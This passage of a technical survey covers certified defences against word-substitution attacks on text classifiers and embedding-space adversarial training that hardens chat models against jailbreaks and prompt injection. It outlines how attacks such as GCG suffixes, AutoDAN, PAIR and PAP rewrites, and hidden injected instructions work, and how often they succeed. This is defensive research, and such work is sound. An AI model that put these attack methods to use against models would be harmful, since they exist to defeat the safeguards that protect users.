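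A certificate can also expose a weakness that an attack misses. Huang and colleagues tested small networks that read film reviews letter by letter, with up to three typing errors per review. A network trained on HotFlip's attacks was 74.9% accurate under HotFlip, but 25.8% accurate when the researchers tried every possible combination of errors. The network trained with IBP was 73.1% accurate on both tests.

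### Smaller boxes

The box shrinks if the synonyms move closer together. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained word vectors with a loss called EIBC (Embedding Interval Bound Constraint), which measures the size of the box around a word:

$$d(w) = \sum_j \max_{w'\in S(w)} |E(w)_j - E(w')_j|$$

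Like FTML, EIBC pushes random other words away until they are a set distance apart. In the example, d is 2 for "film". If training moved "movie" and "picture" 60% of the way towards "film", d would fall to 0.8 and the lowest margin in the box would rise from −0.5 to 0.1, which is enough for a proof.

Adding EIBC to IBP training raised certified accuracy from 76.73% to 84.78% on IMDB and from 69.15% to 76.95% on SST-2. The lower figures come from Wang and colleagues' own version of IBP training, which did better than the original. They used small convolutional networks, and they say IBP is hard to apply to BERT because the bounds become loose in its attention layers.

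A defender can't shrink the boxes to single points by giving all synonyms the same vector, because chains of neighbouring words connect words with very different meanings. Jia and colleagues found that these chains would put 19,122 of their 50,000 words into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Votes over random synonyms

In randomised smoothing, the defender makes many random variations of a text, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. The proof applies to this vote, not to the model's answer on a single text. It uses only the vote counts, so it doesn't require bounds on the network's layers and works for a model of any size or design.

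Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, made the variations by replacing each word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words. If an attacker changes "film" to "movie", the two words' sets still overlap, so many variations of the altered text could equally have come from the original. When the sets share a fraction q of their words, the swap can change any label's share of the vote by at most 1 − q. For R swaps, the limit is

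$$c = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{R} q_i$$

where the product runs over the R words with the smallest overlaps. The correct label may lose c and its closest rival may gain c, so the answer is certain to stay the same if the correct label leads by more than 2c.

If an attacker may change three words, each with an overlap of 0.95, then c is 0.14, and a vote of 80% to 20% is more than enough to certify the text. With 15 such words, c is 0.54 and the required lead exceeds 100%, so no vote could certify the text. Ye and colleagues still certified long reviews in which every word could change, because the overlap is often exactly 1. If a chain of synonyms links fewer than 100 words, all of them have the same set, and swaps among them do not affect the vote.

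On IMDB, SAFER gave BERT a certified accuracy of 87.35%, whereas undefended BERT was 20.1% accurate under TextFooler. On a set of Amazon reviews, SAFER's certified accuracy for a convolutional network was only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for IBP. Certified accuracy also depends on the size of the word sets. For the convolutional network on IMDB, it was 65.58% with sets of 20 words, 81.16% with 100 and 65.13% with 1,000. Small sets overlap too little, and large ones alter the text so much that the model makes more mistakes. SAFER estimates the vote shares from a sample, so its guarantee is statistical, with a small chance of error that the defender chooses.

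Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. Jia and colleagues' method scored 74.2% on IMDB in their own paper, 79.74% in Ye and colleagues' and 67.83% in Wang and colleagues'. SAFER with BERT fell from 87.35% to 69.20% in Wang and colleagues' table, which used Jia and colleagues' list of substitutions. Differences in synonym lists and training probably explain most of the variation.

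### Votes over masked texts

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, needed no synonym list. Their method, RanMASK, hides a random selection of words in each copy of the text and takes a vote over the copies. An altered word has no effect on a copy in which it is hidden. If the text has h words, k of them stay visible and the attacker changes d, the share of copies that show at least one altered word is

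$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

If an attack alters five words of a 44-word news item and each copy shows four words, Δ is 0.39, meaning that about 39% of the copies show at least one altered word. In the worst case, all of those copies switch to a wrong answer, so the correct label needs more than 89% of the original vote to keep a majority.

Zeng and colleagues relaxed this requirement. Some copies that show a targeted word would have voted for the wrong label anyway, so the attack can't cost the correct label those votes. They call the share that would have voted correctly β and require

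$$p - \beta\Delta > 0.5$$

where p is the correct label's share of the original vote. They estimate β as roughly equal to p, which lowers the required vote in the example to 83%.

The estimate of β weakens the guarantee because it averages over randomly chosen positions, and an attacker does not choose at random. Attackers target the most informative words. A model probably answers correctly more often when it can see those words, so β is likely to be higher for them than the estimate. Setting β to 1 would be safe but would certify fewer texts.

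Zeng and colleagues report that RanMASK certified more than half of AG News items against any change to five words, and more than half of SST-2 sentences against any change to two. Both figures seem one word too high. They also report a one-word certificate for SST-2 with only 20% of the words hidden. An altered word would then be visible in 80% of the copies, so p − βΔ could not exceed 0.2, which is too low for a certificate. The printed algorithm returns the smallest number of changed words that fails the test instead of the largest that passes, which would explain the discrepancy.

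When four words of a 44-word item are visible, even a unanimous vote can certify a prediction against at most six changed words, while the usual benchmark lets attackers change 13. Hiding more words raises this limit but leaves less text for the model to classify. With 90% of the words hidden, accuracy was 91.1% on AG News but only 49.6% on the short sentences of SST-2.

*MaskPure* (2024) uses the same estimate of β and reports certificates for at most two words on AG News. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to search ranking models, where an attacker alters a document to change its position in the results.

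### Certificates for insertions and deletions

RanMASK compares two texts position by position, so its certificate doesn't cover added words. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a certificate based on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Replacing "perfect" with the two-token "spotless" falls outside every norm ball but takes only two edits, a substitution and an insertion.

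The method deletes tokens at random and closes the gaps, so the remaining text does not show where they were. If it deletes each token with probability p, it deletes all the tokens affected by r edits with probability pʳ. In that case, the remaining text could equally have come from the original, so the edits can change a label's share of the vote by at most 1 − pʳ.

With a deletion rate of 90%, five edits can change the correct label's share of the vote by up to 0.41, so that label needs at least 91% of the vote. Even a unanimous vote can certify only six edits at this rate. Certifying thirteen edits would require a deletion rate of about 95%, which leaves roughly two tokens of a 44-token text.

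*RS-Del* handles two labels, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extends the method to text classifiers with more. *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the deletion rate vary between inputs, whereas the earlier methods use one rate for all. All three count edits in tokens, so changing a single rare word may count as several edits.

### Random noise on the embeddings

Smoothing can also work inside embedding space. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, added bell-curve noise to the word vectors and took a vote over the noisy copies. Their method, Text-RS, certifies a swap at one position if it is shorter than

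$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the two leading labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A vote of 90% to 10% gives r = 1.28σ. A swap of length 1.0 therefore needs σ of at least 0.78, and five such swaps need 1.74.

The certified region is still a ball, but the defender makes it wide enough to contain the synonyms, which requires a lot of noise. With 768 numbers per token, noise of 0.78 in each number has a total length of about 22, so the model has to recognise a word under noise about 20 times as long as the swap. Text-RS eases this by moving synonyms closer together during training and by letting the model learn to reduce the noise, although less noise also means a smaller certified radius.

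Text-RS covers replacements among a word's k nearest synonyms, provided that the noise is large enough for the most distant one. The main results are accuracy under attack rather than certified accuracy, so it is unclear how often that condition holds. On IMDB, a convolutional network with Text-RS was 81.8% accurate under PWWS, and BERT was 38.3% accurate under BERT-Attack.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, covered four kinds of change, each with its own type of noise: synonym swaps, reordering, insertion and deletion. For synonym swaps, Text-CRS ranks each word's synonyms by similarity and measures an attack by the sum of the ranks. With a noise setting η, it certifies every combination of swaps whose ranks add up to no more than

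$$\max\left\{\frac{1}{2\eta}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B},\; -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln(1-p_A+p_B)\right\}$$

For η = 0.2 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the limit is about 8, which covers eight swaps to the closest synonym or two swaps to the fourth closest. The sum does not include the distance between the embeddings.

For insertions, Text-CRS pads every text to a fixed length with blank tokens. It treats an insertion as replacing a token at the end of the text and then moving the new word into place. It limits the replacement and the movement separately, so the words after the insertion don't count as altered, whereas simply subtracting one text's embedding from the other's would count them. The average certified accuracy was 81.7% across three datasets and two types of model.

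### When the attacker uses other words

The methods differ in how much the defender must know about the attacker's vocabulary.

| Method | Changes that the guarantee covers | Role of the synonym list |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, with or without EIBC | Listed swaps, at every position at once | Determines the box |
| SAFER | Listed swaps, at every position at once | Determines the overlaps |
| Text-CRS | Listed swaps up to a total rank; limited reordering, insertion and deletion | Needed for swaps only |
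| Text-RS | Swaps up to a certain length in embedding space | Determines the noise |
| RanMASK | Any change to a limited number of words | None |
| RS-Del, CERT-ED, AdaptDel | Any limited number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions | None |

Zeng and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. The lists behind common attacks overlap very little, and BERT-Attack has no fixed list. If one replacement in an altered text is missing from the defender's list, the text lies outside the certified set, so the proof does not apply to it. If half of an attacker's candidates were on the defender's list and the attacker picked five replacements at random, all five would be on the list only about 3% of the time.

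The model may still resist attacks that use unlisted words, but this can only be observed in tests because the certificate doesn't cover those words. Wang and colleagues trained models on only some of each word's synonyms and then certified them against the full set. As the share of known synonyms shrank, certified accuracy fell quickly with ordinary IBP training but stayed fairly stable when they trained the word vectors with EIBC and the rest of the network normally. The benefit of training can therefore extend to new synonyms, but the defender still needs the full list to compute the certificate. Ye and colleagues left attacks with unlisted words to future work.

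Masking and deletion avoid the assumption because their proofs depend on how many words change, not on what they change into. A hidden or deleted word has no influence, whether it was a synonym, a misspelling or nonsense. For the same reason, these certificates also cover changes that should alter the answer, such as "love" to "hate". With a synonym list, the defender can certify more simultaneous changes and exclude those that should alter the answer.

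### Checking the real texts

In the example with "film", "movie" and "picture", the model gives the wrong answer at a corner of the box but the right one for every word. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, point out that a whole model can likewise be fragile in continuous space but robust to real words. They avoided the problem by testing only real texts and did not measure how common it is.

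If an attacker may change only a few words, the number of possible texts is large but manageable. A 20-word review with five candidates per word has 142,500 versions with exactly three changes. Yang and colleagues ran the model on every version with up to a given number of changes, for 200 texts per dataset. The table gives the share of texts for which BERT, without any defence, withstood all of these changes.

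| Changes allowed | MR | IMDB | Average time per certified IMDB review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.34% | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 60.0% | 74.09% | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 43.5% | 61.52% | 1.8 hours |

These certificates include no embedding points that match no word, and they do not depend on how far a swap moves a word in embedding space. But they cover only five candidates per word, and they take too long to compute for the 20 changes that the usual benchmark allows in an average IMDB review.

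Texts that fool the model are also rare among the possible substitutions. Yang and colleagues' attack succeeded on 89.9% of the IMDB reviews that BERT had classified correctly, changing 4.5 words on average. Yet for 90.66% of the reviews they sampled, BERT correctly classified more than nine in ten random versions with up to a quarter of the words changed. A certificate must rule out even the rare exceptions, so it is much harder to obtain than good average behaviour.

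### Reach for large language models

Smoothing uses only a model's predictions, so in principle it also works with large language models, but the number of runs is an obstacle. Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 masked copies to certify each text, which is practical with BERT but requires a lot of compute with a model thousands of times larger.

*CluCERT* (2025) adapts smoothing to large language models and synonym swaps, and aims to reduce the computation. It filters the input and calculates the certified radius for the filtered text. The guarantee applies to the text an attacker submits only if the filter handles altered words predictably.

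A vote also requires a fixed set of possible answers, as when a language model labels reviews as positive or negative. Voting usually doesn't work for a chatbot that writes a paragraph, because it may word every reply differently and leave no majority answer to certify.

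## Embedding-space training and text attacks in large language models

A word substitution attack must leave the text's correct label unchanged. Jailbreaks, in which an attacker tries to make a chat model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse, do not have this limit. The attacker can use any wording that works, whether by adding text to the request, rewriting it or translating it. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) therefore treat prompts as triggers for harmful responses, not as inputs whose meaning has to stay the same.

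Jailbreaks that add or rewrite text seem at first to strengthen the norm-ball argument. Added text changes the number of tokens, so the altered prompt lies outside every ball around the original request, and a rewritten prompt may share almost no words with the original. If training protected a model only in the region it covered, training on shifted embeddings of harmful requests would not defend against jailbreaks.

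The experiments below use a few standard attacks. GCG appends a string of tokens that it chooses using gradients. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in response to the target's replies, and PAP rephrases it using persuasion techniques. The attack success rate is now the share of all harmful requests that get a harmful answer, including any that the model would have answered without an attack.

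### Continuous adversarial training, step by step

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, adapted embedding-space training to chat models. Their method, CAT, needs harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal is always "Sorry, I can't do that". Training on one request works like this:

1. Look up the embeddings X of the request's tokens.
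2. Take ten gradient steps that shift the embeddings so as to make the harmful answer more likely, keeping each token within ε of its original position.
3. Adjust the model's weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely on the shifted input.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, seven for each harmful request, so that the model stays useful.

With h for the harmful answer, r for the refusal, and a for the answer to an ordinary prompt u, the loss is, apart from weights on the terms,

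$$L = -\log p_\theta(r \mid X+\delta) + \log p_\theta(h \mid X+\delta) - \log p_\theta(a \mid u)$$

CAT looks for a shift that produces one particular harmful answer, whereas FreeLB accepts any shift that raises the loss. Xhonneux and colleagues also cap the first two terms of CAT's loss, because models trained too far on those terms refused harmless requests.

The radius ε is a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings, which avoids the problem of scale. It was 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2 and 0.075 for Zephyr, all 7-billion-parameter models. For the smaller Gemma and Phi-3 models, the paper gives 0.1 in one place and 0.3 in another. At ε = 0.05, two embeddings of average length would need a cosine similarity above 0.998 for one to lie in the other's ball, and even at 0.3 they would need more than 0.95. In the lookup test on Llama 3.2, the closest alternative token was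 about 0.38 of an embedding's length away, so these balls probably contain few other tokens, if any.

CAT is attractive because it takes much less compute than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on suffixes GCG finds during training. R2D2 needed about 166 million passes through the model, compared with 234,000 for CAT.

### Robustness to text outside every ball

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked each model before and after CAT with 40 harmful requests that were not in the training data:

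| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-Mini, 3.8B | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr, 7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |

GCG's success rate fell sharply for every model, even though a GCG suffix takes the prompt outside every ball that CAT searched. This is the strongest evidence against a simple reading of claim (d), that training offers no protection outside the regions it searched.

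The embedding shifts seem to account for the resistance to GCG. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma on the same kind of data without shifting any embeddings, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, or one request in 40. When they shifted the embeddings with a single gradient step per example, it fell by 62.5 points. Both tests used CAPO, a variant of CAT that doesn't need ordinary conversations as training data because its loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to shifted embeddings and its resistance to GCG, but the significance level suggests they compared only four models.

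The protection was weaker against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. PAIR still succeeded on 77.5% of requests to Mistral, and CAT did not change PAIR's success rate against Phi-3. Some of the robustness also came with a loss of usefulness. After CAT, Phi-3 answered only 65% of a set of harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, compared with 97.5% before.

Local flatness helps explain why small balls protect against word swaps, but it doesn't directly explain these results. That explanation depends on the length of the perturbation, which is undefined for a suffix. A suffix does change how later layers represent the request, because attention mixes information between tokens. Training on shifted embeddings could plausibly make those layers keep producing refusals when such representations change, but Xhonneux and colleagues did not test this.

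### A theory of why the shifts help

Fu and Wang (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They study a much simpler model, with one attention layer and no softmax, on a task unrelated to harmful requests. A prompt contains N worked examples and a question. Each example is a list of numbers x with the label y = w·x. The weights w differ from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples.

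The model first multiplies each x by a matrix W, which represents the embedding table. Fu and Wang point out that a language model also looks up tokens by matrix multiplication, X = VZ. During training, the adversary may shift every embedded example Wx by up to ε. At test time, it instead shifts the last M examples, which represent a harmful suffix, by up to ρ before the model embeds them. The robust risk R is half the average squared error under the worst such shift.

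Fu and Wang prove that

$$R \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

Here σᵢ are the singular values of W after training, and σ_min is the smallest. They measure how much W stretches its inputs in different directions. O(·) omits constant factors. A longer suffix or a larger test-time shift raises the bound, and a larger ε in training lowers it. For example, if W has two singular values, both equal to 1, and there is no attack at test time, the fraction is 2 at ε = 0, 1 at ε = 1 and 0.12 at ε = 2.

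The proof assumes that the inputs are normally distributed, the weights start from a particular symmetric arrangement, and the embedding has no more dimensions than the input. Training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss because the loss itself is too hard to solve exactly.

Fu and Wang conclude that the theorem clearly explains why CAT works against jailbreaks. That goes too far, for four reasons.

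- The test-time attack is still a continuous shift of limited size, applied to examples already in the prompt. A real attacker chooses from a finite list of tokens and can add as many as the prompt allows. One could represent tokens by columns of zeros with a single 1, which are all √2 apart, and set ρ to √2. But such columns do not follow a bell curve, so the theorem would not apply.
- The bound contains the singular values of the trained matrix, which may themselves change with ε. A larger ε lowers the bound for certain only if they stay the same.
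- The constant term remains however large ε becomes. With W fixed, Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model shows that its prediction shrinks to zero for every question as ε grows. No attack can change a prediction that is always zero, but such a model is useless, much like a chat model that refuses everything.
- The effect is tiny at practical radii unless σ_min is tiny too. If σ_min is 1, raising ε from 0 to 0.05 lowers the fraction by less than a thousandth of one percent.

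Their experiments do not test the main prediction either, because ε was 0.05 throughout. Xhonneux and colleagues did vary ε for Gemma. In the main text they report that larger radii made the model more robust and less useful, but in the appendix they describe the opposite trend.

The experiments are more valuable as a replication of CAT. Fu and Wang trained six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and tried each jailbreak prompt five times. After CAT, the average success rates of GCG and PAIR fell on all six models. GCG's rates went from between 11.2% and 84.6% to between 3.4% and 23.6%. PAIR's fell from 56.0% to 12.2% on a newer version of Mistral than the one Xhonneux and colleagues used. But an automatic judge preferred that model's answers to those of an older reference model 91% of the time before CAT and only 16% of the time after.

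Guided by the bound, Fu and Wang also tried a variant that makes the singular values of the embedding matrix more equal. It lowered GCG's success rate against Llama 2 from 23.6% to 15.6% but raised it against Vicuna from 12.6% to 16.4%, while preserving much more of Vicuna's usefulness. The variant also gave the adversarial loss less weight than CAT did, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the singular values.

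### Prompt injection, where shifted vectors did not help

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which embedding-space training failed to improve on ordinary text. The paper studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that a model reads for a user. The model should ignore the hidden instruction and continue the user's task.

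Chen and colleagues' baseline was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on fixed text injections, with a loss that favours the answer to the user's task over the answer to the injected one. They then inserted ten adjustable vectors into each training example, alongside the text of the injection. They tuned these vectors for five or ten gradient steps to make the model follow the injection, then trained the model on the result. They tried three positions for the vectors and state no limit on how far the vectors could move.

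| Position of the ten vectors | Attack success, 5 steps | Attack success, 10 steps | Exam accuracy, 5 steps | Exam accuracy, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered through the injection | 7.0% | 4.4% | 45.3% | 40.4% |
| Between sentences | 3.3% | 2.2% | 45.2% | 25.9% |
| End of the injection | 4.4% | 2.2% | 46.7% | 38.9% |

The baseline did better, with an attack success rate of 1.8% and an accuracy of 46.7% on the same MMLU-Pro exam questions. The undefended model's attack success rate was 98.1%, so most of the protection came from the text injections, which all the defended models trained on. Adding the extra vectors made the results slightly worse. More steps brought the attack success rate closer to the baseline's but lowered accuracy considerably.

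The gap between 1.8% and 2.2% is about 37 of the 9,160 test examples. The test was also weak, because it used six fixed templates similar to those in the training data. The baseline's results are identical to those Chen and colleagues report for Meta-SecAlign, an existing defence, and attacks adapted to Meta-SecAlign succeeded between 84.6% and 95.1% of the time. A success rate of 1.8% on fixed templates is therefore weak evidence of security against a determined attacker. Chen and colleagues do not report adaptive attacks on the models trained with shifted vectors, so those models could be more or less secure than the baseline against such attacks.

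Their main method instead used discrete adversarial training. For each training example, a second language model tried up to 240 injections against the current version of the model, which then trained on the most effective one. With the baseline's loss, this cut the success rates of the three adaptive attacks to between 23.5% and 31.9%. The rates fell to between 7.0% and 12.3% with a new loss that no longer keeps the model close to its undefended behaviour on injected inputs. None of the three test attacks was used in training.

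### Shifting the embeddings of rewritten requests

*MixAT* (2025) describes a way to combine real text with shifted vectors. It first rewrites a harmful request with PAP and then searches the ball around the embedding of the rewritten version. With 𝓡(x) for the set of rewritten versions of a request x, the training region is

$$\{\,E(x')+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\,\}$$

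The balls surround prompts that an attacker might use, but are no wider than before. Half of the training batches use these shifted rewrites, and half use shifted versions of the plain request. A simpler alternative trains separately on unshifted rewrites and shifted plain requests.

The table gives attack success rates for Zephyr on 40 harmful requests. The last column is the share of requests for which at least one of seven tests succeeded, where one of the tests is making the request directly.

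| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Shifted plain requests (CAT) | 47.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 75.0% |
| Rewritten requests | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Both, separately | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| Shifted rewrites and shifted plain requests (MixAT) | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

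Training on shifted vectors protected the model well against GCG's suffixes but poorly against persuasive rewrites. Training on rewrites did the reverse. How well training on real text prepares a model for a text attack therefore depends on the kind of text, and vectors that match no text sometimes work better. The R2D2 version of Zephyr, trained on GCG suffixes, resisted GCG completely but complied with 65% of requests when PAP rewrote them persuasively.

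These figures are noisy. When the researchers repeated the attacks on a single CAT model, at least one attack succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of requests. For MixAT the shares were 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%, so its advantage over CAT is too large to be chance. Its advantage over separate training is less certain in any one comparison, but MixAT did better at eight of the nine mixing ratios for which the paper reports both. MixAT also worked on larger models. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, at least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests after CAT, 100% after training on rewrites alone and 7.5% after MixAT.

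As with word substitution, training on old attacks worked less well than training on new ones. When the researchers generated all the training attacks in advance against the original model, the share of successful requests rose from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama 3. Over-refusal was again a problem, with the Qwen model complying with 98.8% of a set of harmless requests before MixAT and 47.2% afterwards.

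### Which prompts the training starts from

Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training can fail because the search around a training prompt misses the worst perturbation, or because the training prompts do not represent the prompts people use. They think earlier methods addressed the first problem but neglected the second, which is why translating a prompt or changing its tense can still succeed against a model that resists elaborate attacks.

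Hu and colleagues' method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model to generate more varied prompts. Such a model can fill in missing text at any position, so it can start from a harmful answer and propose prompts that might lead to it. They generated 1,000 candidates for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 that worked best against the target model, and applied CAT to them. They set ε to infinity for both DAT and plain CAT, so only the number of gradient steps limited the shifts.

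These are the attack success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 100 harmful behaviours. BoN tries many random variations of a prompt, and the inpainting attack uses prompts from a diffusion language model.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | BoN | Inpainting | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
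| Generated prompts, no shifts | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

CAT failed against the inpainting attack even without a norm-ball constraint on its perturbations. A larger ε would therefore not have helped, and the weakness lay in the starting prompts or in where the search went from them. Changing the starting prompts made a large difference. In a separate test, raising the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the inpainting attack's success rate from 54% to 22%.

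The quality of the prompts also mattered. The model withstood 78% of inpainting attacks after training on the 16 best prompts per behaviour, but 39% after training on the 16 that worked worst against the target model. This was lower than the 46% it withstood after training on one good prompt per behaviour.

BoN succeeded on 88% of behaviours when the model was trained on the generated prompts without shifts, and on none when it was trained with shifts.

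The comparison favours DAT, however, because its training prompts come from the same kind of generator as the inpainting attack. Without that attack, DAT's advantage on Llama 3 disappears. Adding up the remaining success rates, including direct requests, shows that the model could have failed on at most 17% of behaviours after CAT and 18% after DAT. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, DAT did better even without inpainting. PAIR alone succeeded on 14% of behaviours after CAT, while all attacks except inpainting could together have succeeded on at most 8% after DAT.

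### What could reconcile the results

The results differ partly because the papers made different comparisons. Xhonneux and colleagues compared training on shifted vectors with no defence and found that it helped a great deal. Chen and colleagues added shifted vectors to training that already included text like that in the test, and found no benefit. Both results can be true, and *MixAT* reports a version of each. Training on shifted vectors was useful against GCG, which the rewrites did not resemble, but training on rewrites was far better against PAP, the attack that had produced them.

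CAT's success against jailbreaks may also depend on the task. A model under a jailbreak attack needs only one response, a refusal, and the harmful request usually remains recognisable in the prompt. CAT strengthens the link between the request and the refusal. A model facing a prompt injection has to do whatever task the user set and ignore an instruction that would be legitimate if it came from the user. Classifiers under word substitution attacks also have no single safe answer, because each label is wrong for some texts, so CAT's success may not carry over to them.

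The perturbations also differed. CAT shifts the tokens of an existing request by a small fraction of their length. Chen and colleagues inserted new vectors with no stated limit, and such vectors can have effects that disappear when real tokens replace them. Chen and colleagues' model may have used capacity to resist inputs that nobody can type, which would fit its loss of accuracy on exam questions. But Hu and colleagues also removed the limit on ε, and their models kept most of their accuracy, so the missing limit alone probably does not explain the loss.

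Even with the same radius and search, attack success rates depend on how training weights the examples. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, gave more weight to the examples on which the model did worst. For Mistral, this cut the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% with CAPO and from 10.0% to 5.6% with CAT. They tested direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but no attacks in which a language model rewrites the request, the type against which CAT had been weakest.

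None of these papers varies the task, the radius, the position of the shifts and the attack strength one at a time. Running adaptive attacks on the six models that Chen and colleagues trained with inserted vectors would be simple, and it is the most useful experiment still missing.
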